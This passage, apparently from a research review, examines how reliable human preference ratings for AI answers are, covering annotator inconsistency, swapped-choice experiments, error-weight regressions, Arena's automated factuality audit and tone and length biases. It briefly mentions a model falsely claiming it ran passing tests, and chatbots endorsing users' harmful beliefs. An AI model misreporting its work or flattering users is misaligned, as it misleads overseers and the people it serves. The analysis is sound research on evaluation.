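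For the wording test, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On those three pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

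Three pairs are very few, and the rate of large differences ranged from 5% on a question about Goldman Sachs executives to 24.2% on the one about the reactor. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and, for the other four, which prompt was worse. The researchers also chose the 15-point and 30-point thresholds, though they say moving the first to 10 or 20 changes little. Their overall PluriHarms figure of 35.7% inconsistent is less useful because it includes the four pairs that asked for different things. In about 106 of its 240 "inconsistencies", an annotator rated the worse prompt higher, as expected.

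Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much their ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. In the study's most cited result, leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, adding more of them will not cancel the error.

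But the measure does not use repeated items, and the scale stops at 100. A strict annotator who rates every dangerous prompt between 95 and 100 has almost no room to vary, while a lenient one may spread the same prompts from 20 to 80. The strict annotator looks more consistent even if both would repeat every rating exactly. Comparing each annotator's variation with their own overall spread only partly corrects for this.

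The 18.6% seems to be the sum of two results from simulations with five annotators per prompt. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore flip about 11% of verdicts. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, where using even a random half of the annotators would flip some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they call the effect of filtering on training an open question.

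### Swapped choices

Wu tested stability in another way, by telling people they had chosen the answer they rejected. The test adapts a psychology experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces, were handed the photograph of the other, and explained why they had chosen it. Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer as the participant's own choice and asked for a reason.

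Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that said Lucifer's name comes from the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

People knew more about their choices than the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed suggests. In 34.5% of the swaps, the participant's written reason fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it or had not looked closely at the new page. The reason fitted the swapped answer in 21% and was too vague to classify in 35.5% (for example, "Good response. I like it"). Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.

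The experiment is strong evidence against relying on annotators' explanations. It is weaker evidence against relying on their votes, because ordinary annotation involves no swap and Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair again.

### Ratings against rankings

An annotator with a stable preference for one answer over another should also rate that answer higher. Bansal and colleagues collected 1-to-7 ratings of single answers and, independently, choices between the same answers. They converted the ratings into choices, counting a 5 against a 4 as a win for the answer rated 5. Across 500 human comparisons, the verdicts from the two formats matched only 40.6% of the time. Chance alone would produce 33% agreement, given how often each verdict occurred in each format, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.11.

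Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of all comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the ratings favoured one answer and the direct choice favoured the other. Some of these reversals may be ordinary disagreement between people, because the two formats were collected separately.

The format can still affect which method looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then had each pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the rating-trained model was slightly ahead, with a gain of 5 points compared with 4.3.

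Large differences between models seem to show up regardless of how annotators are asked to judge them. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge texts from four models, with five people using each of four methods. GPT-4 came first with every method, but the order of the other three changed. The ranking from pairwise choices was uncorrelated with the ranking from picking the best and worst text in a set, though with only four models, a single swap changes the correlation a lot.

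### Whether more votes solve the problem

The standard defence of inconsistent answers is that noise averages out, which is true of random noise. If each voter picks the better answer 60% of the time, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, reliability was 0.571 for a single annotator's grades and 0.802 for the panel's average grades. On a leaderboard, guessing mostly shrinks the gaps between models. If half the voters guess, a true win rate of 64% falls to 57%, which cuts a 100-point lead to 49 points but leaves the order the same.

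Reward models tolerate random noise fairly well too. Guessing on 40% of pairs would get about 20% of labels wrong. When Wu reversed a random 20% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a small reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 2.5 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers halved once 16% of labels were reversed, and a larger model's gap halved at 33%.

Averaging does not cancel errors that annotators share. Wu also reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, and the small model then changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing labels is harsher than guessing, which would get half of the close pairs right. The data therefore support the defence against random guessing but not against shared errors, and the PluriHarms result is too uncertain to show how common shared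 errors are.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for unstable answers. It surely accounts for some of them, such as the score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, but the evidence counts against it as the main cause. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. In the mouse-tracking study, annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed (57% and 58% of the words) and had spent slightly longer on each word. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which looks more like hesitation than carelessness. However, both groups may have read too little.

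A Bradley-Terry model can include a reliability estimate for each annotator, so that erratic people count for less, but it doesn't replace the repeat test. If each person judges each pair only once, someone who guesses can look much like someone with unusual but stable tastes, since both often disagree with the majority. Repeated items would help to tell them apart. Ghafouri and colleagues also object that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. Whether these richer models, with repeated judgments, would produce better reward models is still untested.

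Repeating items need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. They suggest placing each repeat at least 20 items after the original, preferably in another session. They estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation job.

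## Finding which errors the overall score misses

A repeat test cannot expose a mistake that an annotator misses every time, such as the one about the red pigment in answer B. To find such mistakes, an auditor needs some way other than the overall score to identify the errors in each answer.

Auditors usually start by listing error types that someone outside the project could judge. One group of annotators marks whether each answer contains each type of error. A second group, which never sees the list, gives each answer an overall score. The auditor then fits a regression, a formula that predicts the scores from the marks, to estimate how much each type of error lowers the score. If factual errors barely lower it, the overall score is a poor guide to which model is more factually accurate.

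The people who mark errors and the people who give overall scores have to be separate groups, because seeing the list of error types changes people's judgement. In a 2023 experiment, Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the people who had marked errors. Those scores followed almost every error type more closely than did the scores from people who had not seen the list.

### What each error costs

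The prompts in that experiment asked for product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles. Four language models of the time answered them, and human-written references counted as a fifth system, for 900 outputs in all. Annotators from Prolific, a platform that recruits paid study participants, produced 4,440 annotations, including quality checks. They saw each output in four pairs, once against each of the other systems. Hosking and colleagues averaged each output's four overall scores and took the most common verdict on each error.

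The scorers imagined that they had sent the prompt themselves and rated from 1 to 5 how happy they would be with the answer. The error markers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and earned 60 pence per pair instead of 30. Even so, their agreement varied widely by type of error. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is more reliable than kappa when nearly every mark is "no".

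Hosking and colleagues then fitted a Lasso regression, which chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i - b + \sum_{k} w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{k} |w_k|$$

Here $s_i$ is the overall score of output $i$, $b$ is the predicted score of an output with no errors, $e_{ik}$ is 1 if the output contains error $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the number of points that error $k$ subtracts. With invented numbers, if $b$ is 3.8, a refusal subtracts 1.5 and a factual error subtracts 0.2, the formula predicts 2.3 for a refusal and 3.6 for answer B about the leaves. The second term penalizes every weight that isn't zero, which removes errors that add little to the prediction. The size of the penalty depends on $\alpha$, which Hosking and colleagues set at 0.01.

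Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score by far the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting what the request said) lowered it much less. When Hosking and colleagues left out each error type in turn and refitted the model to the rest, the weights barely changed.

Only the four rarest error types had zero weight, because the Lasso penalty lowers the weights of rare errors most. If an error occurs in a share $p$ of outputs and is unrelated to the other errors, the penalty lowers its weight by about $\alpha / (p(1-p))$ points, stopping at zero. The deductions below are calculated from the published error rates, assuming the usual form of the Lasso and unscaled marks.

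| Error type | What annotators looked for | Share of outputs marked | Approximate deduction from the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | False statements | 6.0% | 0.18 points |
| Inconsistency | Misrepresenting the request | 5.7% | 0.19 |
| Relevance | Going off topic | 5.2% | 0.20 |
| Repetition | Repeated items or phrases | 2.8% | 0.36 |
| Formatting | Ignoring the requested format or length | 2.6% | 0.40 |
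| Refusal | Declining a reasonable request | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| Contradiction | Statements that conflict with each other | 1.6% | 0.65 |
| Fluency | Grammar and spelling mistakes | 1.1% | 0.91 |
| Scope | Acting like a person, or offering impossible help | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe or offensive content | 0.3% | 3.6 |

The regression would have detected a penalty for harmful answers only if it were at least 3.6 points, on a scale that spans only 4 points. The zero therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to harm. *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (Hosking, 2024) also attributes the zero to the data, which contained almost no errors of that kind. An auditor who cares about a rare error has to collect examples of it deliberately.

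The result for refusals is more robust than it appears. Refusals still had the largest weight after the regression's penalty reduced it by about half a point, even though only about 17 of the 900 outputs were refusals. The penalty reduced the weight for factual errors, the most common type, by less than 0.2 points, so the choice of regression doesn't explain their low weight.

### Answers to the wrong question

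For some pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced one answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt. An annotator might see a request to describe a kettle, with one answer about the kettle and another about a desk lamp. The annotator should mark the lamp answer for relevance and inconsistency errors. It should not be marked for factual errors more often than usual, because the same model wrote it and the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request.

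Annotators gave the mismatched answer the lower rating more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it more often as irrelevant or inconsistent, and no more often for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first and then judge the details to match, which psychologists call the halo effect.

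Some annotators may have read "factually incorrect" as "wrong about the kettle", and an unrelated news summary is hard to check without its article. Precise instructions and training would help with that. Either way, a mark for factuality partly records something other than false statements, so asking annotators directly about accuracy doesn't guarantee that their answers measure it.

The halo effect should also have raised the weight for factual errors, but that weight was still low. If annotators report false statements in answers they dislike for other reasons, those reports will coincide with low overall scores even when the facts are correct.

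### Noisy marks, small errors and missing qualities

When annotators mark errors inaccurately, an error can seem to lower the overall score less than it does. In a later part of the same study, on the effects of tone, annotators reported factual errors in 4.3% of the outputs that models wrote without instructions about tone. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a sample themselves and found errors in 20.3%. Their percentages imply that about 12 of 59 outputs had errors, so the margin of error is around 10 points, but even the bottom of that range is more than double the annotators' figure.

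How much this matters depends on which marks were wrong. If a factual error really costs one point, the regression will find a cost of

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{marked}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{not marked})$$

points. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 203 contain an error and annotators mark 43. If all 43 marks are right, the other 957 outputs still hide 160 errors, or 17%, and the estimated cost is 0.83 points. If only 22 of the marks are right, the same arithmetic gives 0.32. Missed errors do limited damage, then, while false alarms can hide most of the effect. The mismatched answers show that annotators do raise false alarms, at least when something else is wrong with an answer.

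This arithmetic assumes that scorers deduct points for every error, including those that markers miss. They probably don't, because a scorer who doesn't notice that the red pigment is wrong can't deduct anything for it. If both groups notice only the 43 most glaring of the 203 factual errors, and scorers deduct one point for each, the regression estimate would be one point per error, when the average over all 203 is 0.21. Noise in the marks could therefore make the overall score look either worse or better than it is. Refitting the regression on a few hundred outputs with carefully checked marks would show which.

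A defender of preference scores could accept the low weight on factual errors and argue that it is right for most of them, since few people would reject a good answer over a slightly wrong number. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It fact-checked 50 conversations between people and chatbots, most of which were about recipes, cities to visit, feelings or moral questions rather than facts. Of the 12 responses that made factual claims, 9 contained at least one error, but usually a plausible one, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title credited to a real author.

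Two of the errors concerned health, though, and one of those understated the maternal death rate in the United States. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. A yes-or-no mark gives a wrong publication year and a wrong death rate the same value, so the regression averages over errors regardless of whether people should forgive them.

People distinguish between kinds of error when they notice them. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), participants scored image descriptions containing different kinds of mistake, and almost every kind got a significantly different score from the others. Participants who could see the picture judged mistakes about colour and about the type of thing shown more severely than those who couldn't. An auditor can have markers grade each error as trivial, misleading or dangerous, then estimate how much each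 grade of error lowers the overall score. If even dangerous errors lower it only slightly, the small penalty can't be defended on the grounds that the errors are trivial.

The list of ten errors also leaves out completeness, which people seem to value highly. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,038 votes from 779 people who compared two full data analyses of their own files. Voters could tick reasons for their choice, including "more accurate", and they ticked "more complete" most often. Stated reasons are weak evidence, given how readily Wu's participants defended choices they had not made. But if people reward completeness, and complete answers contain more claims that can be false, a regression without completeness will underestimate how much people penalize a false claim. Adding a completeness mark to the list would fix that.

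Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much accuracy matters to voters by fitting a model of consumer choice to 115,396 comparisons from Arena's public data. The model included an accuracy score from 0 to 10 for each answer, thirteen other features such as length, tables and tone, and the identity of the language model. Voters valued accuracy most, but an answer scoring 10 beats an otherwise identical answer scoring 7 only 57% of the time, and an estimated 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

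Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that 57% corresponds to about 49 rating points, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. But to gain those 49 points, a model's accuracy score would have to be three points higher on average, and the average scores of the 20 most common models in the data ranged only from 6.5 to 8.8.

The accuracy scores came from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate outputs in place of a person. A second judge put 81% of answers in the same accuracy band (low, middle or high) as the first. Because about 69% of answers were in the high band, chance would produce roughly 53% agreement, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.6. Errors in the scores probably make accuracy look less valuable than it is. But Fradkin and colleagues built their formula so that a less accurate answer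 can never be more attractive, other things being equal, and the 16% figure depends on how they assumed tastes are distributed.

These results are more consistent with those of Hosking and colleagues than the headline findings suggest. Voters care about accuracy, often more than about any single stylistic feature, but a moderately inaccurate answer still wins a large share of its comparisons.

### Arena's audit of two million claims

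Arena published an audit of its own on 14 July 2026. The company said that fact-checking by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect factual accuracy. Instead of asking people to mark whole answers, Arena used software to check individual claims:

1. It drew a random sample of comparisons that people had already voted on.
2. It split each answer into single claims and kept the ones that a web search could settle. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, whether true or false. "The current president is doing a good job" does not.
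3. Automated search agents looked for evidence on each claim and gave a probability that it was true.
4. Arena adjusted those probabilities against a set of claims whose truth it had already established, so that about 90% of the claims rated 0.9 should be true.
5. It averaged the probabilities over all the claims in an answer.

The audit covered more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 ordinary text comparisons, and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 comparisons in which the models could search the web. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text comparisons and 88% of the search ones. According to the checker, 87% of the text claims and 89% of the search claims were true.

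Those percentages are per claim, and an answer with several claims is more likely to contain an error than any single claim is. Text answers averaged five claims. If errors fell at random, an answer with five claims would have a 50% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.87⁵). Search answers averaged nearly ten, which gives a chance of almost 70%. The true shares of answers with an error are likely lower, because errors probably cluster in the worst answers.

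Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much people liked a model and how factual it was. Most of the best-liked models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. People generally preferred Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest ones were generally more factual. Nearly every company's preference scores had risen over time, but only OpenAI had steadily improved its factuality. Arena has since offered a ranking that combines both measures.

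The weak correlation between models can't show that voters ignore facts, because a model's average hides nearly all the cases in which a voter had one accurate and one inaccurate answer to choose from. In the data of Fradkin and colleagues, differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the other 91% was between answers from the same model. Voters could favour the more accurate answer quite often and still produce a weak correlation between models, if the best-liked models also differ in warmth, depth or layout.

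A more direct statistic is the share of comparisons in which the voter chose the answer with the higher truth score. Arena has the votes and truth scores needed to calculate this, but in its post it reports only the correlation between models.

The checker also makes mistakes. Purely random ones should matter little, because even if Arena had spread the 1.3 million text claims over 400 models, each would have had more than 3,000. Mistakes that fall more heavily on some models are a bigger problem. For example, a model that writes about obscure or very recent subjects may lose points because the evidence is hard to find. The adjustment in step 4 doesn't rule this out, because a checker that gave every text claim a probability of 0.87 would match the overall share of true claims exactly but couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

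Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the checking as "very pedantic" and warns that it may not match what is most useful to people. Checking is also easy to get wrong. The page's own example of incorrect information, "The Eiffel Tower is 330 meters tall", has been true since 2022, when a new antenna raised the tower from 324 metres.

Averaging over claims creates further problems. Suppose answer A makes two claims, each with a truth probability of 0.95, and answer B makes ten, nine at 0.95 and the one about the red pigment at 0.05. A averages 0.95 and B averages 0.86, so A scores higher on factuality even if B teaches the reader far more. Adding ten safe remarks to B at 0.95 each, such as that leaves grow on trees, would raise its average to 0.905 without correcting anything. The average also gives a wrong drug dose the same weight as a wrong date.

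An answer that makes no checkable claims can't lose a comparison in Arena's audit. It ties with an answer whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena accepts this because it wants to measure the harm of confident misstatements, and it relies on votes to penalize evasive answers. The audit also skips claims that can't be checked on the web, such as a model's lie that it ran all the tests and they passed when it ran none. It also misses warnings that an answer should have included but didn't.

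Even with these limits, the audit measures accuracy at least as well as a vote does, because voters see the same claims and mostly don't look them up.

### Emotional support

An overall score can miss errors other than false statements. Suppose someone writes that their sister forgot their birthday and obviously doesn't care about them. A chatbot can comfort them ("That sounds painful"), suggest another interpretation ("Could she have been overwhelmed that week?") or agree with theirs ("You're right, she doesn't care"). *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) calls these responses Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Endorsing can sound supportive while reinforcing a belief that is making the person miserable.

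Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the answers. Both roles soothed more than the default. The friend role also endorsed more and reframed less than the default, while the therapist role did the opposite. The model was 13 percentage points more likely to agree with the user's account of why things had happened when it answered as a friend than as a therapist.

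To find out whether ordinary people notice, Chi and colleagues showed 94 American adults one post each, with its three answers in random order. Participants looked for the same behaviours and then rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The default answers averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78.

Two annotators with clinical training independently coded 60 of the same answers. Both saw a form of endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters saw it too in 18 of those (60%). For soothing, the figure was 86%. Lay raters rarely reported endorsement that wasn't there, so their errors were mostly omissions. They missed it even though the researchers had just asked them to look for it. Judging by the experience of Hosking and colleagues, that request should have made their helpfulness ratings more sensitive to endorsement than an ordinary user's.

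The study shows that helpfulness ratings contained little information about endorsement, not that people prefer harmful answers. The difference in endorsement between friend and therapist was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, so even attentive raters might have given the two similar scores. With only 30 cases, the true figure behind the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Participants were also judging support meant for somebody else.

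Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since a person whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that they are right. Chi and colleagues did not track anyone's distress over time, so they can't tell which endorsements did harm. The clinically trained annotators also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing.

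### Choosing a standard when experts also err

A critic who says that voters miss errors relies on someone else to have found them. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers did the careful check themselves. Hosking points out that they are human too, but says that they had "a vested interest in the study" and so took their time. A vested interest can also lead researchers to find the errors their hypothesis predicts. Hosking and colleagues describe their labels as a useful estimate, but not strictly unbiased.

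The right standard depends on the claim being tested. For emotional support, clinicians can identify endorsement, but determining whether it hurt anyone requires knowing what happened to the user afterwards. An auditor should also choose the standard before seeing the votes. One user in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. If users' opinions define accuracy, this user's vote counts against the correct answer.

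Any standard needs its own reliability test. At least two experts should judge the same answers without seeing each other's verdicts, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed. Using only cases where the experts agree, as Chi and colleagues did, gives a cleaner reference but leaves out the difficult cases, where lay raters may do worse and there may be no right answer. Averaging several experts' judgments keeps those cases and reduces the effect of individual quirks.

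The experts' mistakes should also have different causes from the voters' mistakes. If a fluent, friendly answer misleads both the voter and the botanist, they will agree and the audit will miss the error. Arena's agents check claims one at a time, apart from the surrounding prose, which leaves much less room for the halo effect that appeared in the mismatched answers. An auditor can do the same with human experts by giving them a list of claims in random order, although some claims change meaning out of context.

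Using two standards with different weaknesses, such as a web-search checker and a pair of specialists, helps the auditor see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used. If the specialists reject many of the checker's verdicts, the auditor can have a third person review those claims with the evidence in hand. Limiting this review to disputed claims keeps the extra work manageable.

The controlled degradations that Thomas and colleagues recommend avoid part of the problem, because the auditor knows where the errors are. If voters, botanists and the automated checker all judge the same altered answers, the auditor can directly measure the share of planted errors that each of them misses, without using an expert verdict as a reference. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones language models make themselves, so the auditor should copy them from real mistakes in earlier answers.

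## Testing whether style changes the judgement

Voters may have missed answer B's mistake about the leaves because B was warm, confident and neatly laid out. To find out, an auditor has to separate the effect of B's style from everything else that made people like it.

### Why correlation is not enough

Hosking and colleagues had one group of people rate how assertive chatbot answers were, meaning how confidently they were worded, and another group rate their overall quality. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly (0.68). This may be because confident wording impresses people. It may also be because models word answers more confidently when they are more likely to be correct, in which case assertive answers would get higher ratings because they are better. The correlation is even harder to interpret because the question asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers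 tend to be persuasive.

A style feature can be more common in preferred answers even when adding it makes people less likely to choose an answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers rewrote answers so that jargon was the main difference, people chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon probably comes with other things that people like, such as detail. The rewriting was also heavy-handed, however. One example turned a remark about body weight into "adipocyte lipolysis".

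A near-zero correlation between length and preference doesn't show that annotators ignored length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Annotators may hardly have cared about length, or they may have rewarded extra information and punished padding about equally often, so that two large effects cancelled out.

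### The controlled test

The solution is to vary one property and keep the rest the same. For the question about leaves, an auditor could write the false sentence as "The red pigment is there all summer too" or as "I think the red pigment may be there all summer too". Each annotator sees one version, chosen at random, and says whether the answer contains a factual error. Other annotators see confident and hedged versions of the correct answer, which shows how often people report errors that aren't there. If annotators catch the mistake less often in the confident version, the wording is the cause, because random assignment leaves no other systematic difference between the groups.

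The sentence with "may be" makes a weaker claim than the other, so an annotator could reasonably judge it more leniently. The worry about assertiveness is that annotators do the opposite and are more lenient towards the confident version.

An auditor should also confirm that readers notice the intended difference. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) paired scientific findings with a language model's rewrites of them and asked people which text stated the claim more confidently. It randomised the order of the pairs and which text appeared on the left. People could take part only if they matched the majority's choice on at least four of five screening examples.

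Rewriting an answer to change its style can introduce other changes, such as smoother grammar. To limit their effect on the comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add a property, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two versions, both of which had been rewritten. The content can still differ. In their example for length, the longer answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day, which the shorter one doesn't mention.

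If a model writes each version from scratch, the content will differ, and the auditor has to measure the true errors separately. Suppose 30% of answers contain an error, whether the model writes plainly or assertively. Annotators catch 70% of the errors in plain text and 50% in assertive text, and raise no false alarms. They will report errors in 21% of the plain answers (0.30 × 0.70) and 15% of the assertive ones (0.30 × 0.50). A developer who relied on those reports would think assertive writing had made the model more accurate.

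To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs this many outputs per version:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.21(0.79) + 0.15(0.85)\,]}{(0.21 - 0.15)^2} \approx 640$$

The test needs far fewer outputs if the auditor plants a known error in each one. The auditor can then compare the catch rates of 70% and 50% directly, and the same formula gives about 90 outputs per version.

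### Hidden instructions about tone

Hosking and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023, using models that wrote from scratch. They gave five language models the same sorts of prompt as in their first experiment, but added one of four instructions that annotators couldn't see: be cautious and uncertain, be authoritative and persuasive, use simple words as if talking to a child, or use technical language like an expert. Including a baseline with no added instruction, the models produced 1,500 outputs.

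Separate groups of annotators rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. They made 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. Because tone could change how often the models were actually wrong, the researchers carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: annotators' rate | Factual errors: researchers' rate |
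|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Across the three levels of assertiveness, annotators reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs and the most in the cautious ones. The researchers found the opposite order. The same thing happened with inconsistency (misrepresenting the request). Annotators reported it in 2.6% of assertive outputs, while the researchers found it in 19.3%.

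Hosking and colleagues conclude that annotators trust assertive text more and miss more of its errors. Some of the difference could also come from annotators wrongly reporting errors in the cautious outputs. Those outputs got the lowest quality ratings, and the first experiment had already shown, with mismatched answers, that annotators report factual errors in answers they dislike. The two explanations can't be distinguished from error totals alone, so an auditor would need to compare the annotators' and researchers' marks for each output.

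Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors annotators reported. The researchers found fewer errors in complex text than in simple text, but their percentages work out to 11 outputs against 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Repetition is a useful comparison because annotators can see it without looking anything up. Annotators reported it in 1.2% of assertive outputs, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. In outputs with complex language, the figures were 3.2% and 15.2%. Reluctance to check Wikipedia can't explain these gaps, although the researchers' figures again rest on fewer than ten outputs each.

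The experiment has other weaknesses:

- The researchers' samples were small. The percentages imply that they checked facts in about 57 assertive outputs, 59 baseline ones and 48 cautious ones. The shortfall in annotators' reports was about 17 percentage points larger for assertive text than for cautious text, with a margin of error of roughly 15. Between assertive and baseline text, the difference was only 6 points, which is well within the margin.
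- The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison and say that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. But leaving them out may have removed the prompts that the models found hardest. The cautious answers that remained were also shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.
- Assertiveness and complexity were entangled. People tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive too.
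- The researchers served as their own experts.
- The models date from 2023. Newer models make different mistakes, and people now have several more years of experience with confident chatbots.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a related problem in several languages, though relying on an answer is different from failing to mark its errors. The 2023 result is good evidence that tone can distort a count of errors, but it can't reliably be used to estimate the size of the effect in a current leaderboard or training set.

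### Why more votes do not help

Collecting more votes works when annotators' mistakes are random. Suppose instead that a confident tone leads each annotator to pick the worse answer 60% of the time. A majority of five is wrong whenever three, four or all five of them are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68$$

The majority vote of five annotators is therefore wrong more often than a single annotator, and the majority vote of 101 would be wrong about 98% of the time. The extra votes also narrow the error bars, so the wrong result looks more certain.

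Majority votes on individual errors have the same problem. In the invented example, a majority of five would catch 84% of the errors in plain text but still only 50% in assertive text, which widens the gap from 20 points to 34. The auditor could instead count an error if any of the five annotators reports it. This would catch at least 97% of errors in both versions if annotators miss errors independently, but some errors are so obscure that all five will miss them. And if each annotator wrongly reports an error in 5% of correct answers, the group would do so in 23%.

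### Length

In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. That pattern can't show whether people like length for its own sake.

A controlled test by Bharadwaj and colleagues suggests that people don't prefer longer responses. For each property tested, three annotators judged each of 100 pairs. In the pairs with a clear winner, people preferred the lengthened version 33.7% of the time. The study's reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time.

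Annotators agreed much less than the published figures suggest. The agreement rate for length was 71.9%, but Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Three people tossing coins would score 75% on that scale, or about 71% if they also guessed "tie" a third of the time. A single vote about length therefore carried little information. The lean towards shorter answers is still too large to be due to chance, since the percentages imply that the longer version won only 30 of 89 pairs.

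Lawyers behaved differently when they compared legal documents. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by instructions about things like depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience chose the document meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons between two levels. But quality and length were strongly correlated in these documents.

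Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the lower-quality documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 matched pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance is associated with length. If the better documents' overall win rate of 66.9% applies to these pairs, their advantage is 16.9 points, of which length accounts for about 11 and everything else about 6. Reversing the lengths would turn the 11 points into a disadvantage, so the better document would win only about 45% of the time.

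This calculation assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. It also doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because making the weaker document longer may also have made it better. Good legal analysis covers edge cases and competing interpretations, which takes space.

The two results are compatible. It is easy to see that a padded answer about exercise wastes time, but much harder to tell whether three extra pages of a legal memo are necessary, so a busy reader might take length as a sign of thoroughness. If so, length should affect judgements most when answers are hardest to check. An auditor could test this by running the same manipulation on tasks where answers are easy to check and tasks where they are difficult to check.

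### Formatting and agreement with the user

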